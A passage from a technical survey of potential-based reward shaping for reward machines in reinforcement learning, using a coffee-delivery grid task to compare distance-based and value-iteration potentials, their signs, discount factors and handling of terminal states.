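| Potential with coffee | −1 | 3 |
| Shaping for a self-loop without coffee | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shaping for picking up coffee | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Shaping for a self-loop with coffee | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Shaping for delivering | 1 | −3 |
| Shaping for breaking a decoration without coffee | 2 | −2 |
| Shaping for breaking a decoration with coffee | 1 | −3 |

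The agent also receives the task reward of 1 for delivering. The formula 4 − d would give the goal a potential of 4, but step 4 of the procedure replaces this with 0.

Both columns reward the pickup more than waiting, but the first pays the agent for waiting and the second charges it. The reason is that the two potentials differ by a constant, c = 4, in every state that does not end the episode. Adding c to the potentials of two such states changes the shaping term between them to

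γ(Φ(u') + c) − (Φ(u) + c) = F − (1 − γ)c

On a self-loop, u' = u, so the reward for waiting falls by (1 − γ)c, here 0.4, from 0.2 to −0.2 without coffee and from 0.1 to −0.3 with coffee. On a step into a final state, whose potential stays at 0, the shaping term falls by c. The starting potential is c higher, so by the telescoping identity every return falls by c and the optimal policy stays the same.

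The constant can still affect learning because, by Wiewiora's result, the potentials act like the initial estimates of an unshaped tabular Q-learner. Under −d, these estimates are −2 and −1, lower than any return the task can give, so almost any action the agent tries looks better than those it has not tried. Breaking a decoration without coffee gives a shaped reward of 2 immediately. Delivering on step 12 has a higher shaped return of 2.31, but the agent has to discover this while its estimates for the unexplored actions are still 0.

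Under the potential 4 − d, the equivalent starting estimates are 2 and 3, higher than any return in the task. Every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to others. Toro Icarte and colleagues got a similar effect by initializing their tables to 2. But the agent then has a lot to unlearn, and the delivery step has a total reward of −2 even with the task reward included.

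With the potential −d, the shaping term d(u) − γd(u') equals the drop in distance, d(u) − d(u'), plus (1 − γ)d(u'). A scheme that rewards only the drop omits the (1 − γ)d(u') term, so for γ below 1 it is not potential-based shaping with this potential.

The designer can also multiply all potentials by a constant to suit the scale of the task reward. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme of this kind by Lavaei and colleagues. The potential is 0 in the starting state, rises towards a chosen constant κ as the distance falls, and is 1 at acceptance. With κ = 0.5, the coffee-held state would have a potential of 0.25. The shaping reward is the difference in potential without a discount factor, so it matches the theorem's formula only for γ = 1.

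### Shortest or longest path

The procedure above finds the shortest path to acceptance. A designer can instead count the edges on the longest path that visits no state twice. This is easy in a small automaton, but no fast general method is known for large graphs with cycles.

The two counts agree in the coffee task as drawn so far, but they differ if the machine has an extra edge from "no coffee" straight to "goal", for a cell that is both a coffee machine and the delivery office. The shortest distance from "no coffee" then falls to 1, the same as from "coffee held". Under 4 − d, both states have a potential of 3, and the shaping reward for picking up coffee is −0.3, the same as for waiting. The longest path from "no coffee" still has two edges, so the potentials based on it stay at 2 and 3, and the shaping reward for the pickup is 0.7.

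If no cell on the floor is both a coffee machine and an office, the agent can never take the new edge. The shortest-path distance still counts that edge, which removes the only useful signal. The longest-path distance errs in the opposite direction, because it can include detours that a good policy would never take.

### Discounted distance and zero optimal Q-values

In the robotics experiments from the previous section, Camacho and colleagues used Φ(u) = γ^d(u), where γ is the learner's discount factor. They built the graph from demonstrations. Feature detectors reduced each camera image to a list of facts, such as whether the gripper held a block, and each distinct list became an automaton state. They added an edge between two states if one directly followed the other in some demonstration. In one task, the arm had to place three blocks on their plates. With two blocks placed and the third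 on the table, two steps remain, a pick and a place, so the potential is γ².

Picking up the third block then gives a shaping reward of γ · γ − γ² = 0, as does every other step before the last on a shortest path. For the last step, the paper gives the goal a constant potential c chosen so that 1 + γc = γ, so the task reward and the shaping term also sum to 1 + γc − γ = 0. For γ = 0.9, c is about −0.11. The paper also states that γΦ = 1 in goal states, but this contradicts the equation and looks like a slip, so a designer should use the equation.

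They prove that the best Q-value in every state is then 0, on two assumptions:

- A single action can bring about any feasible transition of the reward machine.
- The right action brings about that transition with certainty.

The proof requires only the optimal value of the rescaled task, in which the constant c lowers the reward for success from 1 to γ (see the shaped return formula in the previous section). Under the two assumptions, the best policy from a state at distance d succeeds on step d and earns γ^(d−1) · γ = γ^d. This equals the potential, so subtracting the potential leaves an optimal shaped value of 0. A step that does not follow a shortest path has a shaped Q-value below 0.

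Camacho and colleagues argue that targets near 0 make training large networks more stable. They note that *LTL and Beyond* had already used the same potential without identifying this property.

The assumptions suit a robot arm whose actions are complete "pick" and "place" movements. They fail in the coffee grid, where each transition takes several moves. The potential γ^d is 0.81 without coffee and 0.9 with it. If the quickest delivery takes 12 steps, the optimal shaped return from the start is 0.9 × 0.9^11 − 0.81, or about −0.53. The return is negative because 0.81 is too high a potential for an agent that far from delivery.

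Even so, the rewards in the coffee task have convenient signs. If we set the potentials of both final states back to 0, the agent gets −0.081 for waiting without coffee, −0.09 for waiting with it, and 0 for picking it up. It gets 0.1 for delivering the coffee, including the task reward, and −0.81 for breaking a decoration without coffee or −0.9 with it. None of these rewards is larger in magnitude than the task reward.

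### Weighted edges

Counting every edge as 1 treats an edge that almost any event can trigger the same as one that requires a rare combination. In *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes measure progress for robots that may be unable to finish their task. Their planner first maximises the probability of finishing, then maximises progress where finishing is impossible, and then minimises the expected time or cost. It uses progress as an objective, not a shaping term. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts their notion of progress as an automaton state's distance from acceptance and uses it to design intermediate rewards.

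The weighted distance in this line of work gives each edge the length

log₂(2^|AP| / m)

where AP is the set of propositions, 2^|AP| is the number of possible sets of events, and m is the number of those sets that trigger the edge. An edge that every set triggers has length 0, and one that a single set triggers has length |AP|. If all sets were equally likely, the length would be minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the edge fires on a given step. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths in graphs with weighted edges, replaces the plain backward search.

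The coffee task has three propositions (coffee, office and decoration), so there are eight possible sets of events. The pickup edge requires coffee and no decoration, which leaves two sets, with or without the office, so its length is log₂(8/2) = 2. The delivery edge also has length 2, so the weighted distances are 2 and 4, twice the unweighted ones.

The weights matter once we add the shortcut for a cell that is both coffee machine and office. Only one set of events triggers the shortcut, so its length is 3. The weighted distance is then 3 without coffee and 2 with it, whereas the unweighted distance was 1 for both. With Φ = −d and γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 for picking up coffee and only 0.3 for waiting without it, so shaping again favors the pickup.

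But the weights depend only on the logic of the task, not on the layout of the building. If no cell has both coffee and the office, the true probability of the shortcut is 0, and its length should be infinite instead of 3. Similarly, an edge that needs only one proposition has length 1 whether the agent takes two steps or two hundred to reach a place where that proposition is true.

### What the distance misses

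All these distances depend only on the automaton, so they ignore how long each stage takes in the environment. For example, Balakrishnan and colleagues consider the task of reaching a region within four steps. The automaton counts the elapsed time with separate states, each with an edge to acceptance in case the agent has just arrived. All the counting states therefore have a distance of 1, whether the agent is next to the region or too far away to reach it in time. In a related experiment on a 6 × 6 grid, the agent learned no faster with Lavaei and colleagues' scheme than with the sparse reward.

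Distance potentials can send the agent in the wrong direction when the automaton's branches have unequal lengths. In another of their tasks, the agent must reach D on a 16 × 16 grid, either by visiting A and then B on the way or by visiting C. The route through C has fewer automaton edges, but walls make it much longer in the grid. The starting state has a distance of 2 (C, then D), and so does the state after A (B, then D). Visiting A therefore earns no progress reward, while visiting C earns one immediately. The sparse reward did well on this task, and the distance potential did much worse. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that the automaton draws the learner towards C, where it gets stuck in a local maximum.

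If distance were measured by the longest path, it would be 3 at the start, 2 after A and 1 after B or C. The agent would then earn some reward for visiting A, but it would still earn more immediately by visiting C. This could delay learning by drawing the agent towards C, but the faster route would remain optimal because the shaping is potential-based.

Balakrishnan and colleagues address this by measuring part of the distance in the environment. Their potential combines the distance from the agent's position to the next region with estimates of the distances between the regions that follow. It depends on both s and u, so it changes as the agent moves within a stage. However, it requires regions with known coordinates and does not account for walls. In the branching task, it treats both routes as roughly equal instead of favouring C.

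Distance to acceptance also assigns the same value to different kinds of progress. If an agent has to collect coffee, mail and a parcel in any order, the states "coffee collected" and "mail collected" have the same distance, even if the remaining errands are next door in one state and require a trip across the building in the other. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) criticises automata more generally on these grounds, arguing that a single representation of the whole task hides much of how the agent is fulfilling it.

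### States that cannot reach acceptance

A failure state has a distance of ∞, which can't be used directly to calculate shaping rewards. If the state ends the episode, step 4 of the procedure sets its potential to 0. If the episode continues, as in an advising problem where the agent has broken a prerequisite but still has time left, the designer needs a finite value.

In their 2018 paper, Camacho and colleagues gave a potential of 0 to states that cannot lead to acceptance and positive potentials to the rest. An agent that makes the task impossible therefore loses its accumulated potential and earns no shaping reward by waiting afterwards. In their 2020 robotics paper, Camacho and colleagues did not need a separate rule for the states in their graph, because each comes from a demonstration that ends in success and so has a path to the goal. For other states, 0 still fits the formula γ^d,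 which tends to 0 as the distance d grows.

Balakrishnan and colleagues define the distance as ∞ for states that cannot reach acceptance. The scaled potential of Lavaei and colleagues, as they present it, would then be −∞, as would the conversions −d and |U| − d. A programmer may replace ∞ with a large number such as 10^6, but this makes the shaping rewards very large. In the coffee task under 4 − d, a continuing failure state would then have a potential of about −1,000,000. The agent would receive a shaping reward of about −900,000 on entering it and 100,000 on each step there. If the process runs forever, the discounted positive rewards cancel almost all of the initial penalty. But a learner with a task reward of 1 would still have to fit numbers a million times larger, and if the episode stopped soon after the failure, most of the penalty would remain.

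## Setting potentials by value iteration over the reward machine

Value iteration computes the potentials from the rewards on the machine's edges. It therefore avoids three problems with a distance potential, which ignores those rewards, needs a special rule for failure states, and does not work for tasks that never end. Camacho and colleagues proposed this method for reward machines in *LTL and Beyond* (2019), and Toro Icarte and colleagues adopted it in their later work.

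The method treats the reward machine as a small decision process, as if the agent could choose events directly. Its states are the automaton states, and its actions are the possible sets of propositions. Choosing a set σ in state u moves the machine to the next state u' with certainty and yields the reward on that edge. The value v(u) is the largest discounted reward that any sequence of events from u could yield.

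### The algorithm

1. Set v(u) = 0 for every automaton state, including the terminal ones.
2. Go through the non-terminal states one by one. For each edge out of u, add the edge's reward to γv(u'), and replace v(u) with the largest of these sums.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full sweep changes nothing.

As a formula, the update is

v(u) ← max over σ of [ r(u, σ) + γv(u') ]

where r(u, σ) is the number that the machine outputs in u on the events σ.

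In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, u0 (no coffee) stays at 0 on the first sweep, because its edges carry no reward and lead to states whose value is still 0. The state u1 (coffee held) rises to 1 because of the delivery edge. On the second sweep, the pickup edge gives u0 the value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third sweep changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with v(u0) = 0.9 and v(u1) = 1. A failure state in which the episode continues would keep the value 0, because no reward can follow. The designer therefore does not have to replace an infinite distance by hand.

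In a patrol task that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent returns to A, the values depend on each other. If v_A is the value while heading for A and v_B the value while heading for B, then v_A = 1 + 0.9v_B and v_B = 0.9v_A, which gives about 5.26 and 4.74. The sweeps approach these numbers without reaching them exactly, so a program that runs until the values stop changing ends only because of rounding, here after fewer than 200 sweeps. A designer can stop earlier, because any bounded numbers make a valid potential and the remaining error affects only how useful it is. However, the discount factor, here 0.9, must be below 1, or the patrol values would grow without limit.

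A sweep takes little computation if the program loops over edges rather than over every possible set of events. The office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight propositions, so each automaton state has 256 possible sets of events, but the table for the coffee task has only six rows. They also note that faster algorithms exist for decision processes without randomness.

### Why the reward machine has to be simple

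Step 2 compares numbers, so it needs a number on each edge, which only a simple reward machine has. In the running-robot task, for example, the edge for completing a lap has no one fixed reward because of the force penalty.

A designer could still drop the penalty, run value iteration on the fixed rewards that remain, and shape the full task with the resulting potentials. The theorem holds for any potential, so this would leave the optimal policies unchanged, but the potentials would contain no information about the penalty.

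### When the values agree with distance to acceptance

If the machine pays 1 for entering an accepting state, pays nothing else and then ends the episode, the best sequence of events is the shortest one. A state at distance d then has the value

v(u) = γ^(d−1)

This is the discounted distance γ^d from the previous section, divided by γ. Ranking the states by either value gives the same order as ranking them by d.

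Value iteration and distance to acceptance can favour different tasks when the rewards differ. Suppose the agent can deliver coffee in two transitions for a reward of 1 or a parcel in three transitions for a reward of 5, and the first transition commits it to one of them. The distance to acceptance is 2 at the start, 1 after picking up the coffee and still 2 after the first step of the parcel task, so only picking up the coffee counts as progress. With γ = 0.9, value iteration favours the parcel, giving 4.05 at the start, 1 after picking up the coffee and 4.5 after the first step of the parcel task.

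Value iteration misses the same facts about the environment as distance does. If we add the edge for a cell that is both a coffee machine and an office, v(u0) rises to 1, whether or not the building has such a cell. The algorithm also treats each stage as a single step, so v(u) is usually too high. Every run in the environment produces some sequence of events, and v(u) is the best discounted reward over all sequences, so no policy can earn more than v(u) from u, and most earn much less. For example, the coffee route that delivers on step 12 returns 0.31, while v(u0) = 0.9.

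### The sign of the potential

Both papers set Φ(u) = −v(u) and explain that the negation "encourages the agent to transition towards RM states that correspond to task completion". The obvious choice is Φ(u) = v(u), which makes the potential rise as the agent gets closer to the reward. The table gives the shaping term on every edge of the coffee machine for both signs, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 in both terminal states.

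| Step | Task reward | Shaping with Φ = −v | Shaping with Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Picking up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Waiting with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delivering coffee | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

"Waiting" here means any step that leaves the automaton state unchanged, including a step towards the coffee. Waiting earns a small reward with the negative sign and incurs an equal penalty with the positive sign. With the negative sign, breaking a decoration earns about ten times as much as waiting, 0.9 or 1, a drawback that Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge. Picking up coffee earns 0 in both columns.

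The agent gives up 0.09 on the step when it picks up coffee, which exactly cancels its later gain from collecting 0.1 per step instead of 0.09. The rise therefore gives the agent no net incentive to collect coffee, contrary to what Toro Icarte and colleagues argue. An agent that never picks up coffee collects a discounted total of 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9. An agent that picks up coffee on its first step and keeps it forever collects 0 on that step and 0.1 on each later one, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting.

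The larger delivery reward, 2 instead of 1, makes no difference to the best policy, although *LTL and Beyond* also says that it ensures the optimal policy finishes quickly. For an agent next to the office with the coffee, delivering now returns 2 with the negative sign, while waiting one step first returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. With the positive sign, the two returns are 0 and −0.1, and without shaping they are 1 and 0.9. Delivering now is better by 0.1 in all three cases.

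We can check the same thing on a complete run. Suppose that the agent picks up coffee on step 5 and delivers it on step 10. Discounted to the start, the amounts are:

| Part of the run | Φ = −v | Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping on steps 1–4, without coffee | 0.310 | −0.310 |
| Shaping on step 5, the pickup | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping on steps 6–9, with coffee | 0.203 | −0.203 |
| Shaping on step 10, the delivery | 0.387 | −0.387 |
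| Total shaping | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Task reward | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Shaped return | 1.287 | −0.513 |

A negative potential raises the return by 0.9, and a positive one lowers it by 0.9. For a run that delivers on step 12, the return goes from 0.314 to 1.214 or −0.586. The shift is −Φ(u0) for every policy, so neither sign changes which policy is best. If negation helps, it must be by changing how the agent learns.

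### Shaping and initial Q-values

Shaping a tabular Q-learner with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to its initial Q-values, so the potential acts as a first guess at the values. Wiewiora proves this for any initial table Q₀ in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003).

Let Q be the shaped learner's current table and Q' the unshaped learner's. Suppose that Q' still equals Q + Φ when both learners process a step from (s, u) to (s', u') with task reward r. The shaped learner moves its entry for the chosen action in proportion to the error

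r + γΦ(u') − Φ(u) + γ max Q(s', u', a') − Q(s, u, a)

The unshaped learner uses the error

r + γ max Q'(s', u', a') − Q'(s, u, a)

Replacing Q' with Q + Φ in the second expression adds γΦ(u') from the maximum and −Φ(u) from the last term, which makes the two errors identical. Both learners therefore change their entries by the same amount, so Q' = Q + Φ still holds after the step and, by induction, throughout training. On a step that ends the episode, neither error contains a maximum, but the two still match because Φ(u') = 0.

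The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by softmax, because softmax depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Softmax picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action taken next, and to versions of both methods that update several past steps at once.

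Wiewiora concludes that in an environment with discrete states, a designer may as well put the potential into the initial table and leave the reward unchanged. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the equivalence for the tabular case only. A neural network has no separate entry for each state that a designer could set, so a shaping term is often the more practical way to give it the same prior knowledge.

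The equivalence also makes it possible to judge a potential before training by how far the initial Q-values are from the optimal ones. Wiewiora warns that if they are below the optimal values, the number of steps a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The number grows only polynomially if the initial values are above the optimal ones and the environment is deterministic.

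### What the negation does to the initial values

In their grid worlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues start every entry of the Q-table at 2. Adding the potentials to these entries gives the initial values of the equivalent unshaped learner. The table below shows these values, along with those for a learner that starts at 0. Each cell gives the value without coffee, then the value with coffee.

| Initial table | No shaping | Φ = −v | Φ = +v |
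|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 2.9 and 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.9 and −1.0 | 0.9 and 1.0 |

No policy in the coffee task can earn more than 0.9 without coffee or 1 with it. A starting value of 2 is far too high, and the learner has to lower it through experience. The negative sign lowers it to 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it before training starts, which is much closer to the true values but still high enough to encourage exploration. The positive sign raises it to 2.9 and 3.0, so the learner has to lower it even further.

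By a rough calculation, the negative sign could save nearly 10,000 updates on a floor of 100 cells with four moves and two automaton states, which has 800 entries. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.5. If all entries fall together and no reward arrives, each update replaces an estimate q with 0.5q + 0.5 × 0.9q = 0.95q, so each entry takes about 12 updates to fall from 2 to 1.1. Real estimates do not fall so evenly, but the order of magnitude is large for a small grid world.

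This explanation of the negation is an inference from Wiewiora's result and the published settings, and neither paper gives it. It also differs from the reason the papers state, which would require the two starting values to be in the opposite order. With 1.1 for the no-coffee state and 1.0 for the coffee-held state, a learner initially estimates a pickup at 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and a step without a pickup at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. If this explanation is right, the negation helps by lowering the estimates overall, even though it slightly discourages the pickup.

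If the inference is correct, an unshaped learner that starts at 1 instead of 2 should do about as well as one that starts at 2 and receives the shaping term with Φ = −v. This would be easy to test. For a learner that starts at 0, the positive sign should work better, since it gives starting values of exactly 0.9 and 1.0. With the negative sign, that learner would start below the true values, which is the case Wiewiora warns about. A neural network usually starts with outputs near 0, although the equivalence does not strictly apply to it. In both papers, shaping with the negative sign helped tabular Q-learning but not deep Q-learning. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because deep learning differs from tabular learning in too many other ways.

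Other researchers use the positive sign. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) defines a potential for the same coffee task, also with γ = 0.9, to reward the agent for getting closer to acceptance. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* likewise assigns higher potentials to states nearer the accepting one. Anyone who copies a potential between codebases should therefore check its sign and the initial Q-values used with it.

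### Shaping relabelled experience

Toro Icarte and colleagues combine shaping with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), the replay method mentioned in the background section. For each environment step from s to s', CRM produces one experience for every non-terminal automaton state ū. Each experience includes the next automaton state ū' and the reward that the machine would have output from ū.

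Each of these experiences needs its own shaping term, γΦ(ū') − Φ(ū). Computing the term once, from the real automaton state, and copying it to all the experiences is an easy mistake to miss. Suppose that the agent walks into the office without coffee, and Φ = −v. The real step is a self-loop in u0 and has a shaping term of 0.09. Relabelled as a step from u1, the same move delivers the coffee, so its shaping term should be 1 and its total reward 2, but the copied term makes the total 1.09. If the agent later makes the same move while really carrying coffee, the total is 2. The learner then receives two different rewards for the same transition of the product MDP, depending on the machine's real state, and the shaping terms no longer cancel as the theorem requires.

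The safest implementation adds the shaping terms to the machine's edges before training. The shaped machine is still a simple reward machine, and CRM can read the correct reward for every relabelled state from it. Toro Icarte and colleagues' convergence proof for CRM with tabular Q-learning still applies, because it relies on a relabelled experience having the same probability as a real one from that state, and shaping does not change any probabilities.

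### A separate discount factor for the machine

So far, value iteration has used the learner's γ. With this choice, if the machine gives reward only at acceptance, the shaping term is exactly 0 on every step before the last on a shortest path, as with the discounted distance in the previous section.

The learner's γ is also the wrong discount for a whole stage. It applies to a single move in the environment, whereas one transition of the machine may take many moves. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, therefore run value iteration with a smaller discount factor of its own, γ_RM. Their system trains agents from camera images. A language model writes the reward machine from an instruction in English, and a vision-language model works as the labelling function. They use γ = 0.99 for the learner and γ_RM = 0.9 for the machine, and they discount the reward on an edge as well:

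v(u) = max over edges of γ_RM (r + v(u'))

They use v itself as the potential, with a positive sign, although they cite *LTL and Beyond* as the source of this kind of shaping. In the coffee task, their formula gives values of 0.81 without coffee and 0.9 with it. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from value iteration at the learner's own discount factor. All rewards include the task reward.

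| Step | γ_RM = 0.99 | γ_RM = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting without coffee | −0.0098 | −0.0081 |
| Picking up coffee | 0 | 0.081 |
| Waiting with coffee | −0.0099 | −0.009 |
| Delivering coffee | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With the separate discount factor, the pickup stands out clearly from waiting. In general, a transition that reduces the distance to acceptance from d to d − 1, with d at least 2, earns

γ_RM^(d−1) (γ − γ_RM)

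which is positive whenever γ_RM is below γ. With the negative sign, the same transition would earn minus this amount. A designer who combines Φ = −v with a smaller γ_RM therefore charges the agent for every step of progress before the last. The optimal policy would still be the same, but the immediate rewards would point the wrong way.

The guarantee still holds, because Parac and Ardon keep the learner's γ in the shaping term itself.

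If a stage takes about k moves, the natural value for γ_RM is γ^k. With γ = 0.99, Parac and Ardon's γ_RM of 0.9 suits stages of 10 or 11 moves, since 0.99^10.5 is about 0.9. That is reasonable for their 8 × 8 grid world, where the agent visits coloured shapes. But they also use 0.9 in a 3D environment where the agent picks up boxes and balls. Training episodes there average about 146 steps for tasks of three to six pickups, so a stage takes very roughly 25 to 50 steps. By this rule, γ_RM would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

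In long tasks, a very small γ_RM makes the early potentials tiny. When the agent is ten transitions from acceptance, the correct next transition earns 0.035 with γ_RM = 0.9 but only 0.001 with γ_RM = 0.5. A smaller discount factor does not guarantee better learning either. *RECREG* (2026) also computes the potentials with a discount factor below the learner's and gives higher values to states nearer acceptance, and in its tests this shaping made learning less stable.

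A single discount factor also treats all stages as equally long. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, use an alternative, SARSA-RS, which Grześ and colleagues developed. It groups environment states into a few abstract states and learns the value of each during training. When the agent leaves an abstract state after k steps, the update discounts the value of the next one by γ^k. Okudo and Yamada form the abstract states from a list of subgoals, which people without expertise in the task can supply. Each abstract state records how many subgoals the agent has reached, which is the same information that a reward machine for a fixed sequence of subgoals stores in u.

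In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent settles on a route that gets the coffee on step 8 and delivers it on step 12. The learned value of the coffee-held state would approach 0.9^3, or about 0.73, and that of the no-coffee state 0.9^8 × 0.73, or about 0.31. These are the true values at the start of each stage, whereas value iteration over the machine gives 1 and 0.9. However, the learner has to reach the goal before it can learn anything about these values. The potential also changes during training, so Okudo and Yamada rely on Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the theorem for the guarantee.

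### Adding progress within a stage

Better values for the automaton states still do not tell the agent which way to walk within a stage. Parac and Ardon extend their potential to cover this. They use Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a vision-language model looks at images and estimates how far the agent has got towards a goal. For each proposition, this gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the proposition is true. They combine the numbers according to the logic of the edge, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". If c is the resulting closeness to an edge that leads from u to u' with reward r, the potential is

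Φ(s, u) = max over edges of [ (1 − c) v(u) + c (r + γv(u')) ]

The potential moves gradually from the value of the current stage towards the value beyond the edge. In our example, while the agent has no coffee, the potential rises from 0.81 far from the coffee machine towards 0.81 + 0.081 = 0.891 next to it. The shaping rewards are small, but they now depend on which way the agent moves. An agent whose closeness to the coffee is 0.4 receives about −0.0004 for a step that raises it to 0.5, −0.008 for standing still and −0.016 for a step that lowers it to 0.3.

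In Parac and Ardon's grid-world experiments, agents learned faster with potentials from value iteration alone than with the sparse reward. Adding the GVL estimates sometimes sped up early learning further, but errors in the estimates could lower the final performance, as in a task to visit three triangles in order. The estimates did not help in two tasks with more complicated rules. Parac and Ardon attribute this to the minimum, which overestimates progress. For instance, an agent between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but the red triangle may be on the other side of the grid.

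They also trained agents on fixed datasets for 12 tasks in three environments, with and without the GVL estimates. The estimates raised the average success rate in one task, from 0.53 to 0.58. They made no difference in four tasks and lowered the success rate in seven, by at most 0.08. Most of these changes are within the variation between training runs, so the potentials over automaton states seem to have provided most of the benefit of shaping in these tasks.

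Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, also reward progress within a stage, but their rewards are not potential-based. They use value-iteration shaping as their baseline and object that its intermediate rewards have no interpretable meaning. Their reward machine instead receives the distance to the next object as input. One version gives a fixed reward r whenever that distance falls and a larger reward R on arrival. Another gives a negative reward equal to the current distance at every step. In a grid world inspired by Minecraft, agents learned significantly faster with these machines than with the baseline.

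The first version can reward wandering. Levina and colleagues consider a grid with two targets in opposite corners, where the agent may visit either one. Every move brings it closer to one of the targets and so earns r, even if the agent only goes back and forth. An agent that arrives on step T has the return

γ^(T−1) R + r (1 − γ^(T−1)) / (1 − γ)

An agent that never arrives collects r / (1 − γ). The shortest path is therefore best only if r / (1 − γ) < R, which means r < R(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below 0.1.

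With Φ = −v, waiting with the coffee in hand gives the agent a reward of exactly 0.1 per step, which would break this rule. It is harmless there because the delivery step gives an extra reward of 1, the same amount the agent would collect by waiting forever. The machine of Levina and colleagues gives no such extra reward on arrival, so the designer has to keep r small enough and recheck its limit whenever R or γ changes.

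## Handling accepting states, failure states and time limits

Shaping changes the return of a T-step episode by γ^T Φ(u_T) − Φ(u_0), and only the first term depends on the agent's actions. A nonzero potential at the final automaton state therefore acts as an extra reward or penalty for ending there. A shaping scheme has to handle this correctly whether the episode ends in success, in failure or at a time limit.

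### Why final potentials must be zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two final states. From the same state, one action ends the episode in g1 with a reward of 0, and another ends it in g2 with a reward of 100. The potentials are 1,000 for g1, 10 for g2 and 0 for the state before them. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ for g1 and 100 + 10γ for g2, so the agent prefers g1, which has no original reward, whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

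This conflict does not arise in the undiscounted setting of Ng and colleagues. They assume a single absorbing state there, so its potential cannot favour one ending over another. Grześ notes that Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be 0 on steps out of the goal, but the conflict comes from the step into the goal, whose shaping reward contains γΦ(goal).

In an earlier thesis, Grześ proposed setting the whole shaping term to 0 on the last step. This only moves the problem back one step, because the sum then contains γ^(T−1) Φ(u_(T−1)). For example, let the coffee task have potentials of 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it, and let γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent has the coffee, the office is eight steps away and there is a decoration next to the agent. If the last step has no shaping term, breaking the decoration immediately gives a return of 0. Delivering the coffee gives a reward of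 −0.1 on each of the first seven steps and 1 on the eighth, for a discounted total of −0.04, so breaking the decoration is better. With the full shaping term and final potentials of 0, the returns are −1 for breaking it and −0.52 for delivering the coffee, so delivering is better again.

For γ = 1, giving all final states the same potential C is enough. Grześ shows this by writing the planning problem as a linear program, in which the final potentials add

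Σ P(the episode ends in g) · Φ(g)

to the expected return, where the sum is over the final states g. If every policy is certain to finish, the probabilities add up to 1, and the sum is C for every policy.

With discounting, an equal potential is no longer enough, because the factor γ^T gives an early ending more weight than a late one. Suppose a designer gives every state in the coffee task, including the final states, a potential of 2. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 on every step, whatever the agent does. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step receives −0.2 in total, while an agent that delivers on step 12 receives −1.44 in discounted shaping reward and 0.31 for the delivery, so breaking the decoration gives the higher return. Setting the final potentials to 0 fixes this, because the total shaping reward is then −2 for every episode, however long it lasts.

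The same fault can change the outcome when several agents learn together. Grześ uses a two-step game in which the first agent starts by choosing between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they differ. A large enough potential on the losing final state creates a new Nash equilibrium that ends in the loss, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

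### The reward for breaking a decoration

The value-iteration potentials Φ = −v satisfy the rule because both final states of the coffee task have potential 0. But as the edge table in the previous section shows, they give the agent a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration without coffee and 1 for breaking one with coffee, which seems to reward what the task forbids.

Shaping does not change the optimal policy because it adds the same 0.9 to the value of every outcome from the no-coffee state. Breaking a decoration immediately, waiting forever, and waiting for a while before breaking a decoration are all worth 0 without shaping and 0.9 with it, as the previous section showed for waiting forever. Every successful delivery also gains 0.9, so a delivery on step 12 still beats a broken decoration by 0.31.

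In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues explain that the agent gets the reward for a broken decoration only once but can accumulate reward by avoiding decorations. This is true, but the accumulated reward for waiting never exceeds 0.9. Avoiding decorations is better only because the agent might still make a delivery.

Toro Icarte and colleagues write that they "unfortunately" cannot give good and bad terminal states different potentials, because the theorem assumes that all terminal states have the same potential. When γ is below 1 and episodes can end in more than one way, that potential must also be 0, which is the value they use.

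Equal final potentials also limit what an agent can learn about failure from shaping. From the coffee-held state, the shaping term is −Φ(u1) both for delivering the coffee and for breaking a decoration. The rewards for these two steps therefore differ by exactly the task reward of 1, whatever potentials the designer gives the non-final states. The designer can still make both steps look better or worse compared with waiting. With a potential of 0.9 for the coffee-held state, breaking a decoration gives a reward of −0.9 and delivering the coffee gives 0.1.

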